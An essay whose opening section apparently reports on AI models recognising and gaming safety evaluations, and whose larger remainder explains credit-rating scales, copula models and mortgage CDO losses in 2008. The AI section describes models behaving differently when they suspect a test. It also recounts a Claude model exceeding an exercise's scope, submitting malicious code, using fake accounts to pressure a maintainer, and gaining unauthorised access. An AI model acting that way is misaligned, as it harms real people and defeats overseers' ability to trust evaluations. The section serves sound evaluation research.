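Volkswagen's engineers had to write their software on purpose, but an AI model can develop evaluation awareness without anyone intending it, because a model that understands its situation well will often notice that a test scenario looks artificial. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a Chinese model, noted in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level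 of American ones in a few months.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have been convinced of this, and even if it was, that wouldn't prove it changed its behaviour, so the score from such a test could still be accurate.

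A single score can't show whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 test cases, and in 960 of the 1,000 it considers that it might be in a test. If the 20 failures are spread evenly, the model misbehaves 2 percent of the time whether or not the thought occurs to it. If all 20 fall among the other 40 cases, it misbehaves half the time when the thought doesn't occur to it. The score is 2 percent either way. Looking at the 40 cases separately would help only a little, because a model with a true failure rate of 7 percent would still behave perfectly in all 40 about one time in twenty.

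Developers therefore need to measure how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic has tried to do this by examining a model's internal activity. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36 percent. But, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

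A direct way to find out is to change what the model believes and compare its behavior. In peralice's small experiment, the line that sharply reduced Claude Fable 5.2's illegitimate shortcuts lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The newer model's lead was therefore 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. Rankings can also become less reliable. Across a larger set of tests built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, but peralice tentatively judged the two about the same on other measures, such as overclaiming and exploiting weak graders.

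Volkswagen's software always made the car look better, but the models in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison looked worse in tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken view of the test's purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

It is risky to excuse bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. In July 2026, for example, during a cybersecurity test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to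 accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

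Testers can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the investigations of the July incident, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from the newer models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Either would lower the rate of misbehaviour in tests, so a lower rate doesn't show which explanation is right.

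The closest equivalent to driving a Volkswagen on the road is to compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real use. OpenAI has started to track the gap between them directly, and *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. But outside researchers could test a Volkswagen on any public road, while the developer holds most of the records of what a model does for its users. An unreleased model has no record of public use, so a grade issued before release would have to rely on tests, simulations and any internal use by the developer.

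## Does a credit rating letter state a rank or a probability?

Anyone can check credit ratings against decades of recorded defaults. The right check depends on whether the letters form an ordinal scale, where only the order has to be right, or a calibrated one, where the default rates also have to be right.

### What the agencies say their letters mean

The three largest agencies all describe their ratings as rankings or define them in words. Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2024) describes the agency's ratings as opinions of relative vulnerability to default that "do not imply or convey a specific statistical probability of default". Fitch publishes past default rates for each letter but warns that future rates could differ materially.

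S&P Global Ratings (2025) gives no numerical probability of default for any letter rating. A BBB borrower has "adequate" capacity to pay, and a BB borrower is "less vulnerable in the near term" than borrowers with lower ratings. The CC definition comes closest to a probability, because it means S&P expects default to be "a virtual certainty", however long it takes.

In *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023), Moody's describes its ratings as opinions of "ordinal, horizon-free credit risk" that do not target specific default or loss rates. "Horizon-free" means that a rating does not refer to any particular period, so it cannot be read as a probability of default, which has to cover some length of time.

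Moody's used to make a stronger claim. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, part of Moody's 2017 settlement over its pre-crisis ratings, quotes the company's definitions from March 2007. Moody's then intended each letter to have the same expected loss rate over a given period for everything on its global scale. Outcomes could contradict this claim even though it did not commit Moody's to a particular number. If Baa mortgage securities had five times the loss rate of Baa companies over the same ten years, Baa would not have the same meaning for both.

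### The numbers behind the letters

An agency can rate a company without writing down a probability, because a committee can judge that one company is weaker than another. That doesn't work for a security backed by a pool of a hundred loans. To estimate how often the pool will lose more than 10 percent of its value, a model needs a default probability for each loan, so the agencies had to attach default probabilities to their letters.

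Coval and colleagues reproduce the figures that Fitch used to rate collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities made by pooling loans or bonds and selling slices of the pool. Their table covers four of the ten speculative ratings and all ten investment-grade ratings, the range some investors must stay within.

| Rating | Default probability over ten years | Annual default rate |
|---|---|---|
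| AAA | 0.19% | 0.02% |
| AA+ | 0.57% | 0.06% |
| AA | 0.89% | 0.09% |
| AA- | 1.15% | 0.12% |
| A+ | 1.65% | 0.17% |
| A | 1.85% | 0.19% |
| A- | 2.44% | 0.25% |
| BBB+ | 3.13% | 0.32% |
| BBB | 3.74% | 0.38% |
| BBB- | 7.26% | 0.75% |
| BB+ | 10.18% | 1.07% |
| B | 27.67% | 3.24% |
| CCC | 48.52% | 6.64% |
| C | 95.00% | 29.96% |

The steps between ratings are uneven. Going from AAA to AA+ triples the ten-year probability of default, going from A+ to A raises it by about an eighth, and going from BBB to BBB- nearly doubles it.

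Some of these differences are too small to verify. Suppose the true rates for A+ and A companies were exactly those in the table, and companies defaulted independently. A study would need to follow about 67,000 companies in each grade for ten years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), which studies corporate defaults up to 2024, covers roughly 6,800 companies across all grades in 2024.

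Moody's built its own table in 1989 from very little data. It took the ten-year default rates of companies rated A, Baa, Ba and B between 1970 and 1989 and assigned them to the middle step of each letter (A2, Baa2, Ba2 and B2). It set the Aaa and Aa2 rates below their historical levels and interpolated the rates for all other ratings and periods. It then multiplied every default rate by one average loss rate, based on ordinary unsecured debt, to produce its Idealized Expected Loss table. Moody's calls the figures "highly stylized" and says they are not meant to match past or future results. As of 2023, it had not published a revision.

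These tables turn the ratings of the assets in a pool into default probabilities for the model, and turn the model's estimate of expected loss back into a letter.

The second job went slightly wrong for years because the models discounted future losses but the table did not. A $100 loss ten years away counts as about $61 today at 5 percent interest and about $82 at 2 percent. So the same security could get a better rating when interest rates were high. An internal Moody's memo pointed this out in 2004, and one analyst put the effect at no more than one notch, or step on the scale, over ten years. Moody's considered a corrected table and rejected it.

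### Default probability and expected loss

Moody's ratings reflect expected loss, while S&P's mainly reflect default risk but may also account for how much investors would recover. Ranking the same investments by expected loss and by default risk can produce opposite orders.

The next table rates two invented investments, a secured loan (whose lender can seize property if the borrower stops paying) and an unsecured bond. The loan is about twice as likely to default but loses much less when it does. Each investment gets one letter for its probability of default and another for its expected loss. In both cases, it gets the best letter whose limit it does not exceed. The default limits are Fitch's ten-year default probabilities. The expected-loss limits are half of those probabilities, assuming that investors normally lose half their money in a default.

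| | Secured loan | Unsecured bond |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability over ten years | 3.74% | 1.85% |
| Share of money lost in a default | 22% | 65% |
| Expected loss | 0.82% | 1.20% |
| Letter based on default | BBB | A |
| Letter based on expected loss | A+ | A- |

The bond is three notches safer on probability of default, and the loan is two notches safer on expected loss. An investor who needs every payment on time should care more about the probability of default. A fund that holds hundreds of such investments can absorb individual defaults, so it should care more about expected loss.

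Good recoveries can raise the rating of a structured security (one backed by a pool of assets), but Moody's typically limits the rating to three to five notches above what the chance of default alone would justify. Expected loss also matters outside structured finance, where Moody's (2026) may rate some borrowers above their own government if it expects them to cause smaller losses.

The distinction matters especially for tranches, which are slices of a pool that absorb losses in a set order. Suppose one tranche covers losses from 10 to 11 percent of the pool and another covers losses from 10 to 20 percent. Both default once the pool loses more than 10 percent, so they have the same default probability. But if the pool loses 12 percent, the first tranche loses everything and the second loses a fifth.

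Moody's told the public that its mortgage ratings reflected expected loss. But according to the US Department of Justice, from 2001 its software for these ratings did not calculate expected loss for any tranche below Aaa. Analysts entered the expected loss of the whole pool and the protection needed for an Aaa rating, and a "simple arithmetic algorithm" calculated the protection needed for lower ratings. The algorithm did not account for each tranche's thickness, although separate rules required more protection for thin tranches.

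Moody's had designed the software to reproduce the results of an older model that did calculate expected loss. This shortcut is reasonable while new securities resemble the old ones, but the software's output doesn't show when they no longer do. The software also assumed that a B2 tranche needed protection equal to the pool's expected loss. An internal memo in January 2007 acknowledged that this was wrong and advised staff not to describe the two as the same, because the topic was "pretty sensitive".

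Notes from a committee meeting in October 2007 include the question of whether ratings for one type of mortgage security were closer to default ratings than to expected-loss ratings. That month, a senior manager wrote that a colleague's "initial pass shows that our ratings are 4 notches off". The figure was preliminary and the direction of the error is unclear from the remark, but four notches would be a large error. On Fitch's scale, BBB- is four notches below A and has about four times the default probability.

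### How well the letters rank borrowers

The agencies claim that their ratings rank companies by credit risk, and S&P tests this with the Gini ratio. The ratio is 100 percent if every company that defaulted had a lower rating than every company that survived, and about zero if the ratings did no better than chance. One way to calculate it is to pair each defaulter with each survivor, take the share of pairs in which the defaulter had the lower rating, and subtract the share in which it had the higher one.

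Suppose an agency gives 90 companies a high rating and 10 a low rating. One high-rated company and three low-rated ones default, leaving 89 high-rated and 7 low-rated survivors. There are 384 possible pairs of one defaulter and one survivor. The defaulter has the lower rating in 267 of them and the higher rating in 7, and the rest are ties. The Gini ratio is (267 − 7) / 384, or 68 percent. If twice as many companies in each group had defaulted, investors would have had a far worse year, but the ratio would have risen slightly, to 71 percent, because it measures order and shows almost nothing about the level of risk.

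By this measure, corporate ratings work well. S&P's one-year ratio was 89.4 percent in 2024, compared with a long-term average of 82.9 percent. Of the 130 companies that were rated at the start of 2024 and defaulted that year, 97 were in the CCC/C group, which contained only about 5 percent of rated companies.

The ranking becomes less accurate over longer periods. The average ratio falls to 75.1 percent over three years and 69.2 percent over seven. An agency can do well over one year by downgrading companies whose problems are already obvious, so the longer periods matter more to someone who plans to keep a bond. The order occasionally fails even within a year. In 1982, 4.24 percent of BB companies defaulted, compared with 3.18 percent of B companies. There were only 18 defaults that year, so this could have been chance.

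### Whether a letter keeps the same default rate

Calibration is a harder test. S&P's records show how much the default rate for a single letter changes from year to year.

| Year | BBB | BB | B | CCC/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 0.55% | 1.67% | 13.84% | 33.87% |
| 2007 | 0.00% | 0.20% | 0.25% | 15.24% |
| 2009 | 0.55% | 0.76% | 10.87% | 49.46% |
| 2010 | 0.00% | 0.59% | 0.86% | 22.83% |
| 2021 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.52% | 10.96% |
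| 2024 | 0.05% | 0.17% | 1.72% | 28.36% |
| Average, 1981–2024 | 0.14% | 0.56% | 2.93% | 26.12% |

A company rated B was more than 40 times as likely to default in 2009 as in 2007. In 2009 it was about as likely to default as a company rated CCC/C was in 2021. The total number of defaults also changes with the economy. There were 145 defaults in 2024, and S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up* puts the fall in 2025 at 19 percent, which would mean about 117.

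Recessions explain much of this variation, and the agencies don't claim to remove it. A fairer test is whether a letter's average default rate over good and bad years stays the same. The yearly rate for B companies averaged 5.7 percent from 1991 to 2000 but only 1.9 percent from 2011 to 2020. A calmer economy can't easily explain the drop, because the average for CCC/C companies rose slightly, from 25.5 to 27.7 percent. S&P may have become stricter about which companies get a B, or quicker to move troubled companies down to CCC before they default. An investor who relied on the 1990s figures would have overestimated a B company's default risk in the 2010s by a factor of three.

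The rates also depend on what counts as a default. S&P includes distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company persuades its lenders to accept materially less than it promised. These made up 59.3 percent of defaults in 2024, so excluding them would cut that year's total by more than half.

Ratings are even harder to compare across different kinds of borrower. In 2007 Moody's had two scales for bonds, and its global scale excluded US states and cities. An A for an American city was therefore designed to mean something different from an A for a company. In 2010 Moody's moved its US municipal ratings to the global scale, and many of them rose although the borrowers had not changed.

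Moody's now adds "(sf)", for structured finance, to the letter when it rates securities backed by pools of assets. Moody's says the marker should stop people from presuming that these ratings and ordinary ones "will behave the same", though it still aims for the two to perform about equally over the long run. When regulators first proposed such a marker in 2008, Coval and colleagues thought it was best seen as a warning label.

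An early failure shows why investors needed a probability. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (Gordy and Willemann, 2010) examines a security that insured corporate debt worth many times its own value against default, and typically increased its bets after losses. Moody's gave one of these securities an Aaa rating in March 2007, and it defaulted that November. The rating required a modelled chance of default within a year of less than 1 in 250,000. Since 1920, no corporate bond had defaulted within two years of holding an Aaa rating.

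A single default is strong evidence against a rate this low, though it can't establish the actual rate. Even among 100 such securities, the chance of any default in the first year should have been below 1 in 2,500. Analysts at DBRS, a smaller agency that had not rated the first of these securities, found that reasonable models could justify either AAA or BBB equally well. On Fitch's scale, BBB has about 20 times the default probability of AAA.

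The problem may be recurring in private credit, where investment funds lend directly to companies. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports on research that found that the ratings used for a growing part of this $1.8 trillion market systematically understate risk.

Two kinds of bond with the same default rate can still differ in risk, because even an accurate default probability does not show whether a bond tends to default when the investor's other assets are losing money. Coval and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe bond, which defaults after a hurricane or earthquake. The disaster has little to do with the wider economy, so the investor's other assets will probably be fine. The safest tranches of a large loan pool, by contrast, usually fail only in a severe downturn, when the investor is losing money elsewhere as well.

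### Should each letter have a fixed probability?

Moody's argues that fixed default rates would make ratings less useful. If B had to mean a 3 percent chance of default each year, an agency that foresaw the 2009 recession would have had to downgrade a large share of B companies beforehand, then upgrade many of the survivors for 2010, when the rate fell back below 1 percent. Mass downgrades could also force investors with minimum-rating rules to sell at the worst time. Moody's expects such changes would disrupt investors without meaningfully improving longer-term predictions. Ratings are more stable when agencies don't adjust them for the business cycle, and they still help an investor choose between two companies facing the same economy.

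Critics can reply that people who rely on ratings often need more than a ranking. Coval and colleagues note that under the international Basel rules, banks needed only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, so the rule treated the difference in risk as having a definite size, which a ranking can't provide. The agencies are not solely to blame, because regulators chose to write the rule this way and the agencies' disclaimers were public.

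The objection is harder for the agencies to answer when it concerns their own models. When Moody's rated a CDO made of other rated securities, it converted their letters into default probabilities, used those in its calculations, and converted the result into a new letter. Those calculations make sense only if the probabilities assigned to the original letters are roughly right. Moody's defends its fixed tables as a way to keep different models consistent, and says it adjusts its other assumptions when risks change. But consistency doesn't help if the shared numbers are wrong for a new kind of asset. From 2004, Moody's also used an easier, unpublished target for many Aaa tranches of CDOs, so for those tranches the published letter no longer matched the number in its table.

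An agency could give both a rank and a probability by keeping a stable letter for long-term ranking and publishing a separate default estimate that it updates as the economy changes. Investors and regulators could use whichever suited their purpose. This would work best for the lower grades, where defaults are common enough to check the estimates against. S&P's records contain no AAA company that defaulted within a year, so an estimate for that grade would depend mostly on a model.

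## Why did top-rated mortgage securities fail in 2008?

The AAA ratings on mortgage investments were based more on models than on any long record of defaults, and many of those ratings collapsed in 2008. AAA mortgage CDOs lost far more than AAA mortgage securities. A mortgage security pays investors from a pool of thousands of home loans, while a mortgage CDO pays them from a pool of mortgage securities, mostly the riskier tranches. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that AAA mortgage securities had lost an average of 2.3 percent of their principal (the sum originally lent) by the end of 2013. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) put the average loss on CDOs at 55 percent for the safest AAA tranches and 80 percent for the AAA tranches just below them.

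### How pooling turns risky bonds into safe ones

Coval and colleagues explain the basic technique with two bonds. Each pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and has a 10 percent chance of defaulting. A bank pools the bonds and sells two $1 claims, called tranches, on the pool. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults. The senior tranche fails only if both default.

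If the bonds default independently, the senior tranche fails 10 percent of 10 percent of the time, or 1 percent. Bonds often get into trouble together, though, and default correlation measures how strongly. If *p* is each bond's default probability and *ρ* is the default correlation, the senior tranche fails with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Default correlation | Junior tranche fails | Senior tranche fails |
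|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The two failure rates always add up to 20 percent, because tranching only moves losses from one investor to another. At a correlation of 1, the bonds survive or default together, so the senior tranche is no safer than a single bond.

Larger pools put a larger share of the money in safe claims. With three independent bonds that each have a 10 percent chance of default, and three $1 tranches, the top tranche fails 0.1 percent of the time, the middle one 2.8 percent and the bottom one 27.1 percent. Two-thirds of the money is now in claims that are safer than any of the bonds. These claims are also more sensitive to errors in the estimated default probability. If each bond's true probability is 20 percent instead of 10, the top tranche's risk rises eightfold, from 0.1 to 0.8 percent.

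A bank can repeat the process with the tranches that are hard to sell. In the two-bond example, the junior tranche fails 19 percent of the time. The bank can combine it with the junior tranche of another two-bond pool and sell new senior and junior tranches backed by the pair. If all four bonds are independent, the new senior tranche fails only 3.6 percent of the time. It is much safer than the original bonds, even though it is made entirely from claims that are riskier than they are. A mortgage CDO does this with the lower tranches of mortgage securities.

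### A model of borrowers who default together

Real pools hold too many loans for this kind of arithmetic, so the agencies needed a model of how defaults cluster. Between 2001 and 2004, S&P, Fitch and Moody's largely switched to a family of models known as Gaussian copulas for rating CDOs. Heitfield (2009), in *The Past as Prologue*, sets out the simplest version. It gives each borrower a score for financial health:

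Y = √ρ · X + √(1 − ρ) · U

*X* is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and *U* is the borrower's own luck. Both are random draws from a standard bell curve. The borrower defaults if *Y* falls below a cut-off, which the modeller sets to match the borrower's default probability. For a 5 percent probability, the cut-off is −1.645.

The correlation *ρ* sets how much the shared economy matters compared with each borrower's individual luck. Take a very large pool of loans with a 5 percent default probability. If *ρ* is 0, about 5 percent of them default in any economy. If *ρ* is 0.2, 3.3 percent default in an average economy and 25 percent default in one bad enough to have only a 1 percent chance of happening. If *ρ* is 0.5, 1 percent default in the average economy and 50 percent in the bad one. The long-run average is 5 percent in all three cases, so an investor who sees only the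 average can't tell them apart.

Here *ρ* is the correlation between borrowers' health scores, which is higher than the correlation between their defaults. If two bonds each have a 10 percent chance of defaulting and their scores have a correlation of 0.2, the chance that both default is 1.7 percent. The two-bond formula then gives a default correlation of only 0.08.

Pooling loans averages out the risks specific to each borrower, but not the risk of a bad economy, which affects them all. Heitfield compares a single loan with the senior tranche of a very large pool, each with about a 0.9 percent chance of defaulting in a year. In the worst 2 percent of economic conditions, the loan defaults 8 percent of the time and the tranche defaults 46 percent of the time.

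### What a small error does to a rating

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds to see how much the ratings depended on the inputs. Each bond has a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years and repays half its face value if it does. Such a bond would be rated BB+ on Fitch's scale, just below investment grade. In each pool, the junior tranche takes losses up to 6 percent of the pool, the mezzanine (middle) tranche takes losses from 6 to 12 percent, and the senior tranche takes the rest. The simulation then combines the 40 mezzanine tranches into a new pool and divides that pool into tranches at the same points. The stated correlation is 0.20 between bonds in the same pool and zero between bonds in different pools.

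With these inputs, the mezzanine tranches are rated BBB−. After re-pooling, everything above the first 6 percent is rated AAA. The table shows how changing one input affects the ratings.

| Tranche | Starting rating | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mezzanine | BBB− | B+ | CCC | BB− | B+ |
| Original senior | AAA | AAA | A+ | A+ | BBB− |
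| Re-pooled mezzanine | AAA | BBB− | Below the scale | B+ | C |
| Re-pooled senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

Raising the bonds' default probability to 7.5 percent lowers their rating only from BB+ to BB−, but it lowers the rating of the re-pooled mezzanine tranche from AAA to the lowest investment grade. At 10 percent, that tranche loses half its expected payoff. The original senior tranche's rating falls to A+, but its expected payoff drops by only 0.01 percent.

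The re-pooled tranche is fragile because it is backed only by thin tranches, each of which becomes worthless once its own pool loses 12 percent. A modest rise in defaults can therefore wipe out many of them.

The simulation probably understates the danger. In Heitfield's formula, with a correlation of 0.20, each original pool would lose more than 6 percent about 9 percent of the time, but Coval and colleagues report 2.07 percent. A correlation of 0.04 gives almost exactly their figure, which suggests they used 0.20 as the weight on *X*, where the formula uses the square root of the correlation, √ρ. If so, their 0.40 corresponds to a correlation of 0.16 in the formula, and even that modest value lowers the original senior tranche's rating from AAA to A+.

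The assumption that the 40 pools are independent matters even more, because it keeps the re-pooled senior tranche at AAA in every column. Real mortgage pools all depended on the American housing market.

### Where the agencies got their correlations

Nobody can directly observe the correlation between two mortgage securities, and few such securities had ever defaulted. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) draws on 87 interviews, mostly with people from the industry, to reconstruct how the rating agencies chose a correlation figure.

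S&P originally handled correlation with a rule of thumb. If more than 8 percent of a CDO's pool came from one industry, S&P lowered the ratings of those debts by one or more notches before doing its calculations. When it built its copula software in 2001, it had too few recorded defaults to estimate correlations well. It chose 0.3 for companies in the same industry, partly because this gave results similar to the old rule's.

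S&P then used 0.3 for mortgage securities too. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said the agency had tried to estimate the figure from data but could not get a stable answer, so consistency with earlier practice again influenced the choice. Another source suggests the estimate did come from data. Moody's started from 0.22 for subprime securities, which are backed by loans to borrowers with weak credit, and added 0.1 if both securities dated from the same year. Fitch used about 0.55, but its ratings may have been no stricter, because its software ran the calculation one year at a time, which tends to produce fewer mass defaults.

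A correlation of 0.3 did not look reckless in 2001, when subprime securities typically made up just 30 to 40 percent of a mortgage CDO's pool and S&P assumed a correlation of 0.1 between different types of loan. It even looked cautious after a 2004 paper by Parisi, cited by MacKenzie, reported an average correlation of only 0.06 between losses on pairs of American mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002. But by 2004, subprime securities commonly made up three-quarters or more of the pool, so the 0.3 mattered much more. One interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB mortgage securities unprofitable to create.

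Moody's early correlation figures were largely guesses. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, quotes Gary Witt, a former manager in Moody's CDO unit, as saying that the agency "made them up" by asking its analysts how closely related the securities seemed. Moody's later used historical data, but from years when house prices were rising and few borrowers fell behind. It concluded that two mortgage securities were less closely correlated than two securities backed by credit card debt or car loans. After the losses began, it adopted a correlation assumption two to three times higher.

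### Counting the same diversification twice

Each agency rated a mortgage CDO in two stages. One group of analysts rated the mortgage securities in it. A separate group then used those ratings in the copula model to rate the CDO, without examining the home loans.

This procedure had worked reasonably well for CDOs made of corporate bonds. A company can fail because of a bad product or a dishonest manager, and a pool of a hundred companies spreads that kind of risk. But a mortgage security already contains thousands of loans from around the country, so one family's divorce or lost job hardly affects it. Its main remaining risk is a nationwide fall in house prices, and pooling it with a hundred similar securities does little to reduce that risk. The agencies nevertheless allowed for diversification when they rated the mortgage securities and again when they rated the CDO.

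The thin lower tranches made this mistake very expensive. According to Cordell and colleagues, losses of 8 percent on a typical subprime pool were enough to wipe out its BBB tranches. In early 2007, most forecasts were between 3 and 5 percent. Suppose a BBB tranche covers losses from 5 to 8 percent, and a CDO holds a hundred such tranches from different pools. If every pool loses 4 percent, the CDO loses nothing. If every pool loses 10 percent, all hundred tranches are worthless, and so is every tranche of the CDO, including the AAA ones. The AAA tranches of the original pools would still lose nothing, since on average they started to lose money only after losses of 23 percent.

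An agency could have discovered this by tracing the CDO's risk back to the loans. Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency did so out of curiosity. They applied the simplest Gaussian copula to pools of mortgages, chose settings that matched the usual ratings of mortgage securities, and calculated how often pairs of BBB tranches would default together, which gave a correlation of around 0.8. But these specialists were not responsible for rating mortgage CDOs and knew their method was crude, so they never wrote up the result. At Moody's, Witt got permission for a similar investigation, but a contract dispute kept him from buying the software.

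The agencies did take this approach for CDOs made from tranches of corporate CDOs. They merged the underlying pools of corporate debt and ran the copula on the whole collection, so they counted diversification only once. These products were less profitable to create, and their market stayed far smaller.

The two-stage system also pushed out investors who had been checking the loans. Buyers of BBB mortgage securities had often demanded the records of individual loans, spent up to a week studying them, and refused to buy unless the bank changed the pool. By 2005 and 2006, CDOs were buying about 90 percent of new BBB subprime securities. Some CDO managers still tried to avoid the worst lenders, but once they had agreed to assemble a CDO, they had to find enough securities to fill it.

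Demand for BBB securities exceeded supply, so CDOs increasingly used credit default swaps, contracts that let one party take on the risk of a bond without owning it. Cordell and colleagues found that CDOs used 5,496 BBB subprime bonds a total of 36,901 times, either by holding part of a bond or through a swap. Bonds originally worth $64 billion became $140 billion of CDO assets. An investor who bought several CDOs to spread the risk could easily be exposed to the same bonds several times.

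### How much the AAA securities lost

Cordell and colleagues identified 727 CDOs built from asset-backed securities between 1999 and 2007, worth $641 billion in total. The early ones held many kinds of debt, but by 2006 the pools were mostly subprime securities and tranches of other CDOs. The paper estimates total write-downs, or permanent reductions in principal, at $420 billion. About 71 percent of this had happened by March 2011, so the total depends only partly on forecasts. Write-downs were between 20 and 29 percent for CDOs issued up to 2003, and 84 percent for those issued in 2007.

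Ospina and Uhlig studied mortgage securities, excluding CDOs and securities guaranteed by government agencies. The AAA securities in their data fall into subprime, prime and Alt-A groups. Prime securities contain mostly loans that went to good borrowers but were too large for a government guarantee. Alt-A loans fall between prime and subprime, and many lack proof of the borrower's income.

| AAA investment | Average loss of principal |
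|---|---|
| Subprime mortgage securities | 0.4% |
| Prime mortgage securities | 1.3% |
| Alt-A mortgage securities | 6.5% |
| CDOs, upper AAA tranches | 55% |
| CDOs, lower AAA tranches | 80% |

The mortgage figures are losses up to December 2013, while the CDO figures include write-downs that Cordell and colleagues still expected in 2011. This difference in method is far too small to explain the gap between the two sets of figures.

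Subprime loans went to the weakest borrowers, yet the AAA securities backed by them lost the least, probably because they had more protection. On average, lower tranches absorbed losses of up to 23 percent of a subprime pool, but only up to 6 percent of a prime or Alt-A pool. The rating agencies had recognised that subprime borrowers were risky and had required this extra protection. They seem to have misjudged the borrowers they considered safer more seriously. AAA Alt-A securities issued from 2006 to 2008 lost almost 10 percent.

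Ospina and Uhlig conclude that AAA mortgage securities "did ok" and that their misrating was modest. About three-quarters of them lost little or nothing. An investor who bought them at issue and kept them would have earned roughly 2.4 to 3.3 percent a year on average, depending on what the remaining loans were worth in 2013. Ten-year US government bonds yielded between 3 and 4 percent in 2008. These results are hard to reconcile with the popular account that AAA subprime securities became nearly worthless.

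But the securities lost far more than their rating implied. Moody's top rating allowed for an expected loss of 0.0055 percent over ten years, and the actual average loss was roughly 400 times that. Ospina and Uhlig acknowledge that losses of this size would be normal for a BBB security. By "ok," they mean ok compared with the popular account of the crisis.

Some investors also could not hold their securities to the end. By the middle of 2008, according to Heitfield, AAA subprime securities issued in 2007 were trading at about half their face value. S&P later downgraded 27 percent of the $2.5 trillion of mortgage securities from 2005 to 2007 that it had rated AAA. Fear and a shortage of buyers pushed prices below what the loans would eventually pay, but a bank that had to sell in 2008, or had borrowed against these securities, lost money regardless of what they had paid out by 2013.

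The ratings did better at ranking securities by risk, at least for mortgage securities. Average losses rose with each step down from AAA, to 33 percent for AA, 39 percent for A and 47 percent for BBB. This is weaker evidence of skill than it appears, because the lower tranches of any pool absorb losses first. The ranking was also wrong across the two products, since AAA tranches of CDOs lost a larger share of their principal than BBB mortgage securities did.

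The mortgage securities that Ospina and Uhlig studied, across all ratings, had lost $314 billion by 2013. The CDO total can be higher than this because several CDOs could use swaps to take on the risk of the same bond. When that bond failed, each of them lost money to whoever had bet against the bond. Some CDOs also held tranches of others, so the total can count a single loss more than once.

Ospina and Uhlig argue that losses of this size on mortgage securities can't easily explain a worldwide crisis. Their data leave out mortgage CDOs, which did the most damage to large banks and insurers. MacKenzie reports that major institutions wrote down about two and a half times as much on mortgage CDOs as on mortgage securities. Citigroup lost $34.1 billion on these CDOs, and the insurer AIG lost $33.2 billion on swaps that protected investors in them.

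### Which assumption did the most damage?

The low correlation is the best-known mistake, but the default rates S&P used in its CDO model were also badly wrong. MacKenzie compares the default rates S&P assumed in June 2006 with the actual rates by July 2009 for subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Rating of the mortgage security | Assumed to default within three years | Defaulted by July 2009 |
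|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

A better correlation would have explained only part of the BBB result. Under Heitfield's formula, with S&P's default rate and a correlation of 0.3, at least 56 percent of BBB securities should default in about one of every 2.7 million three-year periods. With the 0.8 from the unpublished check, this should happen in about one of every 660 periods, or once in about 2,000 years. If a crash this bad really happens once in 60 years, then even with a correlation of 0.8, the average three-year default rate for these securities would have to be about 8 percent, or 16 times S&P's figure. The correlation and the default rates were therefore both wrong, and fixing either one alone would have left the ratings far too high.

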